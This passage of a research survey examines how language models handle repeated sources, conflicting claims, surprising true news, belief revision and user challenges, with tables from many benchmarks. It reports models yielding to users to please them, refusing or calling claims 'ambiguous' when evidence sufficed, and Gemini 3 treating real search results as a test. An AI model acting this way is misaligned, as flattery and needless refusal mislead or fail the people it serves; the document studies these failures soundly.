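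Telling models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities for a repeated table as it had originally given when the table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when information from governments and social media users conflicted, although the training had included neither kind of source. Written reasoning might have helped the models notice the copies, but they all had to answer without it.

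#### Paraphrases against independent evidence

A claim repeated on the web usually appears in different words. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents arguing for one side or the other. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents arguing against their initial answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one.

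| Model | Changed answer: distinct documents | Changed answer: paraphrases | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns give the average number of documents needed in cases where the model changed its answer. In those cases, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases, but paraphrases changed more answers in total. Naphade concluded that models rely on repetition more than on the independence of evidence.

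The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of paraphrases. Questions had fewer than five documents per side on average, so models may often have received more paraphrases than distinct documents. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may also have been clearer than text from the web. The results are better evidence that models fail to discount copies than that models find copies more persuasive than independent evidence.

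Models changed their answers less often when Naphade began with one document on each side. Distinct documents were then again more persuasive than paraphrases for Llama 3.1 70B, but paraphrases remained more persuasive for some of the smaller models. A system that searches for opposing views and removes near-copies might therefore be harder to manipulate, although Naphade did not test this.

Larger models tended to change their answers less, but size explained less than half of the variation. Larger models may know more or may be too resistant to new evidence, and questions without an agreed answer cannot distinguish between these explanations.

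### Order and unacknowledged conflicts

If two documents are equally good, their order should not matter. But when Naphade gave models one document supporting their initial answer and one against it, the models kept that answer more often if the supporting document came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%.

Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, found that models favoured later statements instead. They hid three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and varied the statements' position, repetition, layout and relevance to the surrounding text. The models, which included commercial systems, also favoured repeated statements and particular wordings. They almost always chose one of the three statements without expressing uncertainty. The effect of order may have differed because Naphade's contexts were short and Kurfali and Östling's were long.

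Models can often recognise a contradiction when asked about it. The models Naphade tested did so in about 90% of cases, but they were less reliable at explaining their own answers. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, it picked the right one for only 26% of questions.

Models can differ widely in how readily they express doubt when given the option. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with a third answer, "Can't be answered", which was reasonable because nothing in the unattributed tables could settle the conflict. Qwen2.5 32B gave this answer an average probability of 59%, while OLMo-2 32B gave it 0.2%.

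Models can also express too much doubt. In *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake news detection, leading models often answered "ambiguous" or refused to answer even when the evidence was enough to call a claim false. Expressing doubt is useful only if a model does it more often when the evidence is inconclusive than when it is clear.

### Documents, users and stored knowledge

Users' claims may also conflict with both the documents and the model's stored knowledge. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of all three on 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, the prompt could contain a claim about the answer from a user, a document or both, and each claim could be right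 or wrong.

A logistic regression estimated how each source affected the odds of a correct answer. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 model-dataset combinations. Post-training increased the relative influence of documents. In the Llama family, the ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85. But the difference between users and documents almost disappeared when the claims were worded to fit the question instead of just stating an answer.

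To find out whether models could tell helpful claims from harmful ones, Li, Chu and colleagues measured two rates, using prompts with a single claim:

- resistance = P(model keeps its answer | its answer is right and the claim is wrong)
- acceptance = P(model adopts the claim | its answer is wrong and the claim is right)

A model that accepts every claim has an acceptance of 1 and a resistance of 0, and one that ignores every claim has the reverse. The rate at which wrong claims succeed is 1 − resistance, so discrimination is

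acceptance − (1 − resistance) = acceptance + resistance − 1

Both of these extreme models score zero. For claims from documents, the 27 models had an average acceptance of 0.90 and an average resistance of 0.31, giving a discrimination of 0.21. For claims from users, the averages were 0.87 and 0.41, giving a discrimination of 0.28. A model was classed as "impressionable" if its acceptance was at least 0.5 but its resistance was lower. Between 67% and 96% of the models met this definition, depending on the dataset and the source of the claim.

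They then fine-tuned two of the models, either on questions alone or on a mixture that also included right, wrong and conflicting claims.

| Model and training | Resistance | Acceptance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, questions alone | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixture | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
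| Llama 3 8B, questions alone | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixture | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

The mixture made both models much less likely to accept wrong claims and slightly less likely to accept right ones, so they became better at distinguishing the two. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 11% to 52% when the prompt contained wrong claims and fell from 97% to 90% when it contained right ones. The warning about misleading notices described earlier, by contrast, narrowed the gap between correct and harmful actions.

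The claims came without supporting evidence, so a model could judge them only by what it knew or could work out. Fine-tuning on questions alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 66% to 76% when no claims were presented, so better knowledge of the material probably explains part of the improvement in discrimination. The experiment does not show that the models became better at judging evidence. It also presented each claim only once, so it did not test how models respond to a user who keeps insisting.

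### Tests of newer chatbots

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small. Evidence about newer chatbots comes mainly from journalists and fact-checkers, and it is mixed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation. The test used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

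In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity wrote about them. The two tests used different claims, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Published corrections can help a chatbot reject a false story, but Full Fact's results suggest that they don't always do so.

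### Rejecting true news

The plausibility check that made GPT-4o reject a dose of 300 mg can also make a model reject surprising news that is true. In January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, *WIRED* asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about it that morning, along with the AI search service Perplexity. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* notes that Perplexity also got it wrong, but Claude and Gemini did not.

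ChatGPT's training data cutoff of September 2024 does not fully explain the error. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so ChatGPT had probably failed to search the first time. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and used fewer computing resources on it. If systems search less when a question seems implausible, they may miss events that seem unlikely based on their stored knowledge.

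Models may also doubt news even when they have evidence for it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose training data ended in 2024, accused Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. It accepted the date once it had access to current information.

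Access to search did not always remove the doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from 2026, quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro treated real search results as satire, a simulation or a test. The model still nearly always reached a reasonable answer. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes the model treating a nonfiction text about 2025 as fiction while editing it. These are anecdotes about one model, but they suggest that a model can answer correctly by acting as if information is true without believing it.

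Models may not encode the current date consistently. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this indirectly, with questions such as which city hosted the most recent Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" implies a year between 2018 and 2021. Fine-tuned models declined to answer 54% of such prompts, and their other answers did not all imply the same year. Models can also misstate when their knowledge ends. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Grok-4 gave November 2023 as the end of its training data, but its knowledge of events extended to late 2024.

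It is harder to say how often models reject true news. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy was 70% for claims from before 2024 and 49% for more recent ones, but it could have lost accuracy by accepting false claims as well as by rejecting true ones. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' training data ended, all of which the models had judged wrongly without evidence. The models were generally more willing to use documents to fill gaps in their knowledge or update it than to correct confident errors. However, this part of the test contained no false news, so a model that accepted every document would get a perfect score.

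A language model can reject a true claim whether or not it searches for evidence. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model that judged videos by their content alone was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events. Another, which searched for evidence, treated a lack of reports as proof that an event had not happened, although a search can miss reports that use different terms or fall outside the dates searched.

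A lack of reports is stronger evidence against an event when a search would be more likely to find reports of a real one. If a search finds reports of a real event with probability *r*, and never finds reports of an event that did not happen, then finding none multiplies the odds that the event is real by 1 − *r*. One of the videos claimed that an asteroid had struck the Moon. If a search had a 99% chance of finding reports of a real impact, finding none would reduce the odds by 99%. For a local event an hour old, *r* might be only 10%, and finding no reports would reduce the odds by only 10%.

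## How models revise conclusions when evidence changes

When a model accepts a new report, it must also work out which of its earlier conclusions still hold, and it must undo the change if someone withdraws the report. AGM theory sets standards for revising beliefs that a reasoner either accepts or doesn't, while Bayesian updating sets standards for revising degrees of confidence.

### AGM theory

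Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published their theory in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the theory and its later developments still form the core of the field. A reasoner's beliefs form a set of sentences, K, which also contains everything that follows logically from them. The reasoner can change this set in three ways:

- Expansion (K + p) adds a sentence p and whatever follows from p together with K. It removes nothing.
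- Contraction (K ÷ p) gives up p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. It does not add the opposite claim, ¬p ("not p").
- Revision (K ∗ p) adds p and keeps the set free of contradictions. It amounts to giving up ¬p and then adding p, so K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose a reasoner believes that Tweety is a bird and that all birds fly, and therefore that Tweety flies. It then learns that Tweety does not fly. Expansion, which adds the new belief without removing any old ones, would produce a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Revision must remove "Tweety flies" and also either "Tweety is a bird" or "all birds fly", because those two together imply that Tweety flies.

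Logic alone doesn't determine which of the conflicting beliefs to drop. AGM theorists use entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the reasoner would give them up. Someone who has seen Tweety's beak and feathers would rank "Tweety is a bird" above "all birds fly", and so would abandon the general rule.

A rational revision should also satisfy certain conditions, called postulates. The main ones are:

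| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | Always accept the new information |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | Don't end up with a contradiction |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Add nothing beyond what follows from p and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p fits with the old beliefs, just add it |
| Preservation | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ p | If p fits with the old beliefs, give none of them up |
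| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new information makes no difference |

Inclusion, Vacuity and Preservation matter when the new information p is compatible with the existing beliefs K. If p contradicts K, then K + p contains every sentence, so Inclusion sets no limit, and the other two don't apply. Which beliefs the reasoner keeps then depends on how entrenched they are.

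These postulates cover a single revision, and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates extend them to a series. One Darwiche–Pearl postulate is that when a second claim implies the first, learning both in order should have the same result as learning only the second. For example, once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, it should make no difference whether we had first learned that Tweety is a bird.

#### Rejecting new information

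The Success postulate itself requires credulity, because a reasoner that follows it accepts every report, true or false. Its discrimination is therefore zero, however carefully it then adjusts its other beliefs. Defenders can reply that the theory only describes how to make room for p after the reasoner has decided to accept it. The theory then doesn't cover that decision, so a system could satisfy every postulate while believing everything it reads.

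Non-prioritised revision drops Success, so that new information no longer automatically overrides old beliefs. In one version, credibility-limited revision, the reasoner first checks whether p belongs to a set C of claims that it considers credible:

K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p ∈ C, and K ∘ p = K if not

Other versions of belief revision let the reasoner accept only part of the new information. GPT-4o did something similar when it accepted a false but plausible dose of olanzapine from a document and rejected an implausible one. How well this kind of revision works depends on how well the reasoner judges credibility.

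### Bayesian updating

Suppose the probability that a machine has a certain fault is 0.2, and that its alarm sounds on 80% of days if it has the fault and on 20% if it does not. The alarm is therefore four times likelier if the machine has the fault. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the odds by it gives the new odds:

(0.2 / 0.8) × 4 = 0.25 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 0.5. If an engineer then learns that the alarm belongs to a different machine, the alarm is no longer evidence about this one. Dividing the odds by 4 brings them back to 0.25, so the probability should return to 0.2.

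When one piece of evidence is withdrawn, the remaining evidence should still count. For example, an alarm and a second, independent sign of equal strength might together raise the probability of a fault to 0.8. If the alarm is then withdrawn, the probability should fall to 0.5 rather than to its starting value.

Researchers can test a model against two other consequences of the rule. The order of the evidence should not affect the final probability, just as the order of multiplication does not affect a product. A reasoner should also expect new evidence to leave its probability unchanged on average. On any given day, the alarm has a 32% chance of sounding, which would raise the probability of a fault to 0.5, and a 68% chance of staying silent, which would lower it to about 0.059. The weighted average, (0.32 × 0.5) + (0.68 × 0.059), is the original 0.2.

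Bayesian updating has a version of Success, because it treats evidence as certain once it arrives. A reasoner can avoid credulity by defining the evidence precisely. If a colleague mentions the alarm, the evidence is only that the colleague mentioned it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this colleague would report an alarm whether or not one sounded. The report then has a probability of 0.9 if the machine has the fault and 0.6 if it doesn't. The Bayes factor falls from 4 to 1.5, and the probability of a fault rises only to 0.27.

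### Conclusions that lose their support

Tests of how models revise conclusions check for two opposite errors. Inertia means keeping a conclusion that new information has undermined, and needless change means dropping one that still holds.

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024), an early test, adapted a psychological experiment on people to about 30 models. A typical problem began with the premises that she will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. Most models with more than six billion parameters could infer that she will study late. A third premise then added either a further requirement ("If the library stays open, she will study late in the library") or an alternative reason to study late, such as having textbooks to read. Models were expected to answer that she may or may not study late after the requirement, but to keep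 their original conclusion after the alternative reason.

Many of the smaller models almost never changed their answer when they should have. The best models averaged about 50% across problems where the answer should change and problems where it should stay the same. A model that got every first answer right and never changed one would also score 50%. Models that updated more often when they should also tended to abandon more conclusions that still held. Asking models to reason in steps made little difference.

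However, the test partly measures whether a model reads a sentence as people do. In strict logic, the conclusion still follows after the premise about the library's hours is added, because adding a premise never invalidates a deduction. The new premise also follows from what the model already accepted, because if she will study late, she will do so if the library stays open. Under AGM theory, nothing should therefore change. The expected answer depends on reading "if the library stays open" as a requirement. For each question that Wilie and colleagues kept, at least four of five human annotators read the added condition this way. A model that kept its first answer missed a common-sense inference but did not make a logical mistake.

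#### Which postulates models violate

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models on the AGM postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually satisfied Success and Consistency, although a model that believes whatever it is told would also be expected to score high on Success. In single revisions, the models typically erred by changing beliefs unnecessarily, regularly violating both Inclusion (they changed more than the new information required) and Preservation (they disturbed beliefs that it did not affect).

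Over a series of revisions, the models both kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the retraction did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary chat models at single revisions, but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona (2025) also found in *ReviseQA* that models often became inconsistent when facts and rules were added and removed over several turns.

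Small models can be better at updating a conclusion when support for it is added than when support is removed. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, gave four models with up to about four billion parameters short logic problems, edited one premise and asked the same question again. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time an edit added support for a conclusion, but wrong every time an edit removed the support or introduced a fact that defeated the conclusion. In AGM terms, it could expand its beliefs but not contract or revise them. Its accuracy fell from 67% before the edits to 47% after them.

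Qwen3-4B is more than twice as large as Qwen3-1.7B but showed the same 60% rate of inertia. Phi-4-mini did much better, with 20% inertia and 10% needless change. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every edited problem, so it got the problems with missing support right without tracking the support. Each model saw only 20 or 30 problems, so the rates are imprecise, but Qwen3-1.7B's results differed greatly between adding and removing support.

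#### Withdrawing one reason among several

A conclusion can survive the loss of a reason if another reason supports it. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters recognise this. In their simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest-scoring candidate if nobody had priority. The user said that candidate B had priority, so the model chose B. The user then withdrew that statement. The model should have kept B if B also had the highest score, and otherwise switched to the highest-scoring candidate.

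The other tasks involved tracking a changing situation (bAbI) and drawing logical inferences (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives average accuracy. "Reasoning" means the model wrote a short explanation before its second answer.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
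| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Every model chose the right candidate at first, so the fall in accuracy to 46.7% is clear evidence that models changed correct answers needlessly. In the two inference tasks, some of the wrong second answers repeat earlier mistakes, but accuracy still fell by 24 to 32 points when the answer should have stayed the same. Models also differed greatly. When choosing candidates without reasoning, Qwen3-14B was right in 17% of cases where the answer should have stayed the same and in all cases where it should have changed. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 91% and 97% of these cases, respectively.

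The written explanations suggest that one cause was that some models treated a candidate as withdrawn after the user withdrew only the candidate's priority, and so compared only the other two. This confuses removing a reason for a conclusion with denying the conclusion. AGM theory separates the two by distinguishing contraction from revision.

When five models answered without reasoning, instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points in cases where the answer should have stayed the same and 1.9 points where it should have changed. Fine-tuning on a task raised accuracy by 32 to 53 points in that task's cases where the answer should have stayed the same. However, when Park and colleagues trained models only on choosing candidates, accuracy on such cases in the other three tasks rose by just 2 to 6 points. The models may therefore have learned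 what each task requires instead of a general way to reassess evidence.

Differences between the tests may help explain why Dhanda found mostly inertia and Park and colleagues found mostly needless change. Dhanda gave models an edited list of premises, whereas Park and colleagues told them to withdraw a particular statement, which might have served as a hint that their answer was wrong. Dhanda's tests of stability only added irrelevant facts and never removed one of several reasons for a conclusion, so they could not have revealed the error Park and colleagues found.

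### Corrections and distractions

In a longer conversation, a model has to track many such changes in the evidence. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced BeliefTrack, which tests this with two kinds of puzzle. In the first, a hidden rule labels groups of three numbers "yes" or "no", and the model lists every candidate rule that fits the labels so far. In the second, the model reads measurements from an electrical circuit and lists the faults that could explain them. A program works out the correct list after every turn.

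Models can fail in three ways. In a failed stay, new evidence rules nothing out, but the model's list of remaining candidates is wrong. In a failed update, the user corrects an earlier piece of evidence and the model doesn't produce the correct new list, which may include candidates it had eliminated. In a failed isolation, the model answers correctly when the prompt contains only the evidence but incorrectly when it also contains something irrelevant, such as pressure to hurry or an authority's opinion. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B.

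| Version | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| With detailed instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

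The scoring is strict. A list with one missing candidate counts as wrong, and a model fails a puzzle if it makes the relevant error in any of three attempts. If the attempts were independent, a failure rate of 60% would mean that about 26% of single attempts failed. Larger models also made errors in a pilot study of 135 rule puzzles with irrelevant material. The error rate was 20% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

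The original models failed more often when the correction came long after the evidence it replaced. Instructions to keep a list of valid evidence and restore candidates after a correction did not reliably help, and they made updating worse in the rule puzzles.

Reinforcement learning helped far more. Xu and colleagues rewarded a model according to how much its list, S, overlapped with the correct list, S*:

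reward = |S ∩ S*| / |S ∪ S*|

For instance, if two faults were possible and the model named only one, the reward was 1/2. Models also became better at ignoring irrelevant material, even though the training examples contained none. Training on one kind of puzzle improved performance on the other, while scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Skills transferred better here than in Park and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because both kinds of puzzle ask which items on a given list fit the evidence.

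The original model already had some of the ability. When Xu and colleagues asked it to rank the candidates, its top choice was sometimes a correct one that it had left off its list. They also measured the average difference in internal activity between the original and trained models and added it to the original model's activity. This reduced failures by 49 to 92% in the rule puzzles and by 13 to 24% in the circuit puzzles, without changing the weights.

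### How far models move

A model can change its mind in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters a series of coin flips and read off the probability each gave to heads on the next flip. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

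so six heads in eight flips give 0.7. The models generally moved the right way. Smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayesian updating. This is compatible with the coin results because the study measured the correlation between a model's updates and the correct ones, which would still be perfect if every update were twice as large as it should be.

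Models can also get better at interpreting evidence without getting better at making predictions from it. In another of Samanta and colleagues' tests, models read a person's film ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted a rating for a new film. The researchers measured each answer's distance from the Bayesian answer on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the viewer's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. The models had only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. This made some gap unavoidable, but it does not explain why the gap in predicted ratings grew.

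Models can get worse at updating their beliefs as an interaction goes on. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing games with hidden information made roughly Bayesian updates at first, then smaller and less accurate ones in later rounds. Early on, the beliefs that researchers read from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule much better than the beliefs the models stated. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes similar resistance to updating in agents acting in a simulated environment. After taking an action, an agent formed a strong but wrong belief about the result, and observing the actual result hardly changed it.

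Errors in updating can affect a model's later actions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models chose experiments to identify a hidden truth. After a few experiments, they gave the true hypothesis a probability more than 30 points below that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Their updates also reduced their final success rate by at least 30%. Letting the models reason narrowed the gap, and Gemma-4-31B then matched the ideal reasoner's success rate.

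#### Forecasts and human forecasters

Real news rarely comes with a known Bayes factor, so researchers need another reference for how much a forecast should move. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025, revised 2026) introduces EvolveCast, which uses Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The researchers collected 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a related news item. Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters forecast each question with and without the news item. The researchers compared the difference between the two forecasts with the change in the combined human forecast over the same period. They chose this reference over the eventual outcome because a low forecast can be reasonable even if the event later happens.

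In Yuan and colleagues' study, models matched the direction of the human forecast (up, down or unchanged) in only 21 to 35% of cases, and random guessing among the three would match it in a third. These results are less favourable on direction than the paper's conclusion that the models often moved in the right direction but not far enough. The models did better when asked directly which way the news should move a forecast, with the best reaching 49%. More news didn't help the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, whose agreement fell from 34% with the latest item to 30% with the full sequence.

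Part of the gap may arise because the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, a scale too coarse to show a change of two percentage points, while even a tiny shift in the human forecast counted as movement. The forecasters had also probably read more than the one item shown to each model. The models were small, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

#### Scientific evidence

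Newer models can make the opposite mistake. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and several versions of Qwen3-30B on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. The models read up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time. The difference between successive forecasts gives the weight that a model attached to each result:

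weight = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

The unit is the deciban. The alarm in the earlier example, which multiplied the odds by 4, has a weight of 6 decibans.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the updates were the right size by comparing them with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised the comparison as a slope, β, which is 1 if updates are the right size on average and less than 1 if they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. For the original Qwen3 without reasoning, it was 0.13. If a model with that slope raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the evidence would on average have justified raising it only to about 0.23. The two commercial models also clearly overreacted, but less than this.

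Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each had about a 75% chance of rating a true hypothesis higher than a false one. But their probabilities were so badly scaled that their Brier scores (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) were no better than if they had always answered 0.5.

Training Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities improved its forecasts but did not always make its updating consistent. The version that forecast best produced a probability directly from its internal activity. Its Brier score was 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5, but its slope was only 0.41. Another trained version, which stated its probability in words without reasoning first, forecast less well but had a slope of 0.89, close to the ideal.

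The best forecaster also failed two tests of consistency. When Igoe and colleagues rearranged the same evidence, the model favoured earlier results by about 1 deciban, a factor of 1.26 in the odds. They also showed it a supporting and an opposing result together. Its response differed from the sum of its responses to each result alone by 4.2 decibans, a factor of 2.6. For the two trained versions that stated their probabilities in words, the difference was less than 1 deciban. A small difference need not be an error, because the responses should add up exactly only if the results are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is known. The order effect is an error whether or not the results are independent. Written reasoning reduced it by about half a deciban.

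*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found overreaction, using the principle that a reasoner should not be able to predict its own belief updates. Reasoning models searching for good chemical combinations largely abandoned their initial beliefs after the first set of results. Their stated beliefs agreed with those implied by their choices, so the overreaction wasn't just emphatic wording.

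These studies used different models, evidence and reference points, so they don't show that language models in general revise their conclusions too little or too much. A model might underreact to a headline and overreact to a laboratory result. Making models revise more readily would reduce the underreaction but worsen the overreaction.

### Closed puzzles and open questions

BeliefTrack and the candidate-selection task are closed puzzles. They list every possible answer, supply all the evidence needed and have one correct response at each step. This makes errors easy to identify. If a model abandons a candidate who still has the highest score, the cause can't be missing knowledge or a reasonable difference of opinion.

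Closed puzzles leave out much of what makes open questions hard. An investigator who wants to know why an illness is spreading in a town has to think of possible causes, decide which reports are relevant and judge whether to trust them. The person who writes a closed puzzle does all this in advance. A model could get a perfect score by believing every statement labelled as evidence, so a high score doesn't show that it can judge which evidence to trust.

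Training on such puzzles could teach a model to ignore useful evidence. BeliefTrack treats an authority's opinion as noise that the model should ignore, but in a conversation about a diagnosis, a doctor's opinion is evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

Tests based on real forecasts and experiments are more like open questions, but their standards for judging updates are less exact. EvolveCast uses human forecasters as its standard, and they could be wrong. Igoe and colleagues could show that updates were too large on average, but not that any particular update was too large. They also gave models short, structured summaries of experiments and used a set of hypotheses of which half were true, so the models did not have to find evidence in full papers or deal with a field in which most hypotheses fail.

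Researchers can test some parts of belief revision without knowing the right answer, so they can use unsettled questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. A model that reads two studies should arrive at the same probability regardless of their order. If it reads one study and is then told that the data came from an unrelated experiment, its probability should return to what it was before it read the study.

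## When models hold or abandon a view under challenge

Users often disagree with a model without offering evidence, by saying that an answer looks wrong, insisting on another one or repeating themselves. An objection like this is evidence only if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection is then three times more likely if the answer is wrong, so a model that was 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) should lower its confidence to 75% (3 to 1) and keep its answer. If the same user objects again without a new reason, the repeated objection adds almost no evidence.

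Sycophancy means yielding to please the user when the evidence doesn't justify it. Experimenters can observe that a model changed its answer, but not why. SycEval, a common test, calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and one from wrong to right "progressive", but counts both towards its overall sycophancy rate. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this doesn't distinguish justified corrections from giving in to pressure.

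### Challenging right and wrong answers

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured the two kinds of change separately in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After each multiple-choice answer, right or wrong, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. The model could then write a short or long reply before giving its final answer.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
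|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

The challenge gave no hint about which answer was right, but it gave the model a chance to check its work. The models corrected far fewer errors under the short limit, so a test that allows only short replies can make the useful habit of rechecking an answer look harmful.

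The overall effect also depends on how often the first answer is right. If that share is *a*, the model abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when *a* is below c/(c + k). Qwen3-4B got 66% of the general knowledge questions right at first, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 points. If the two rates stayed the same, routine challenges would lower its accuracy on questions easy enough for it to get more than 76% right at first, because it would have more right answers to lose. Uncertainty doesn't explain all the right answers it abandoned, since it abandoned 11.3% of those to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

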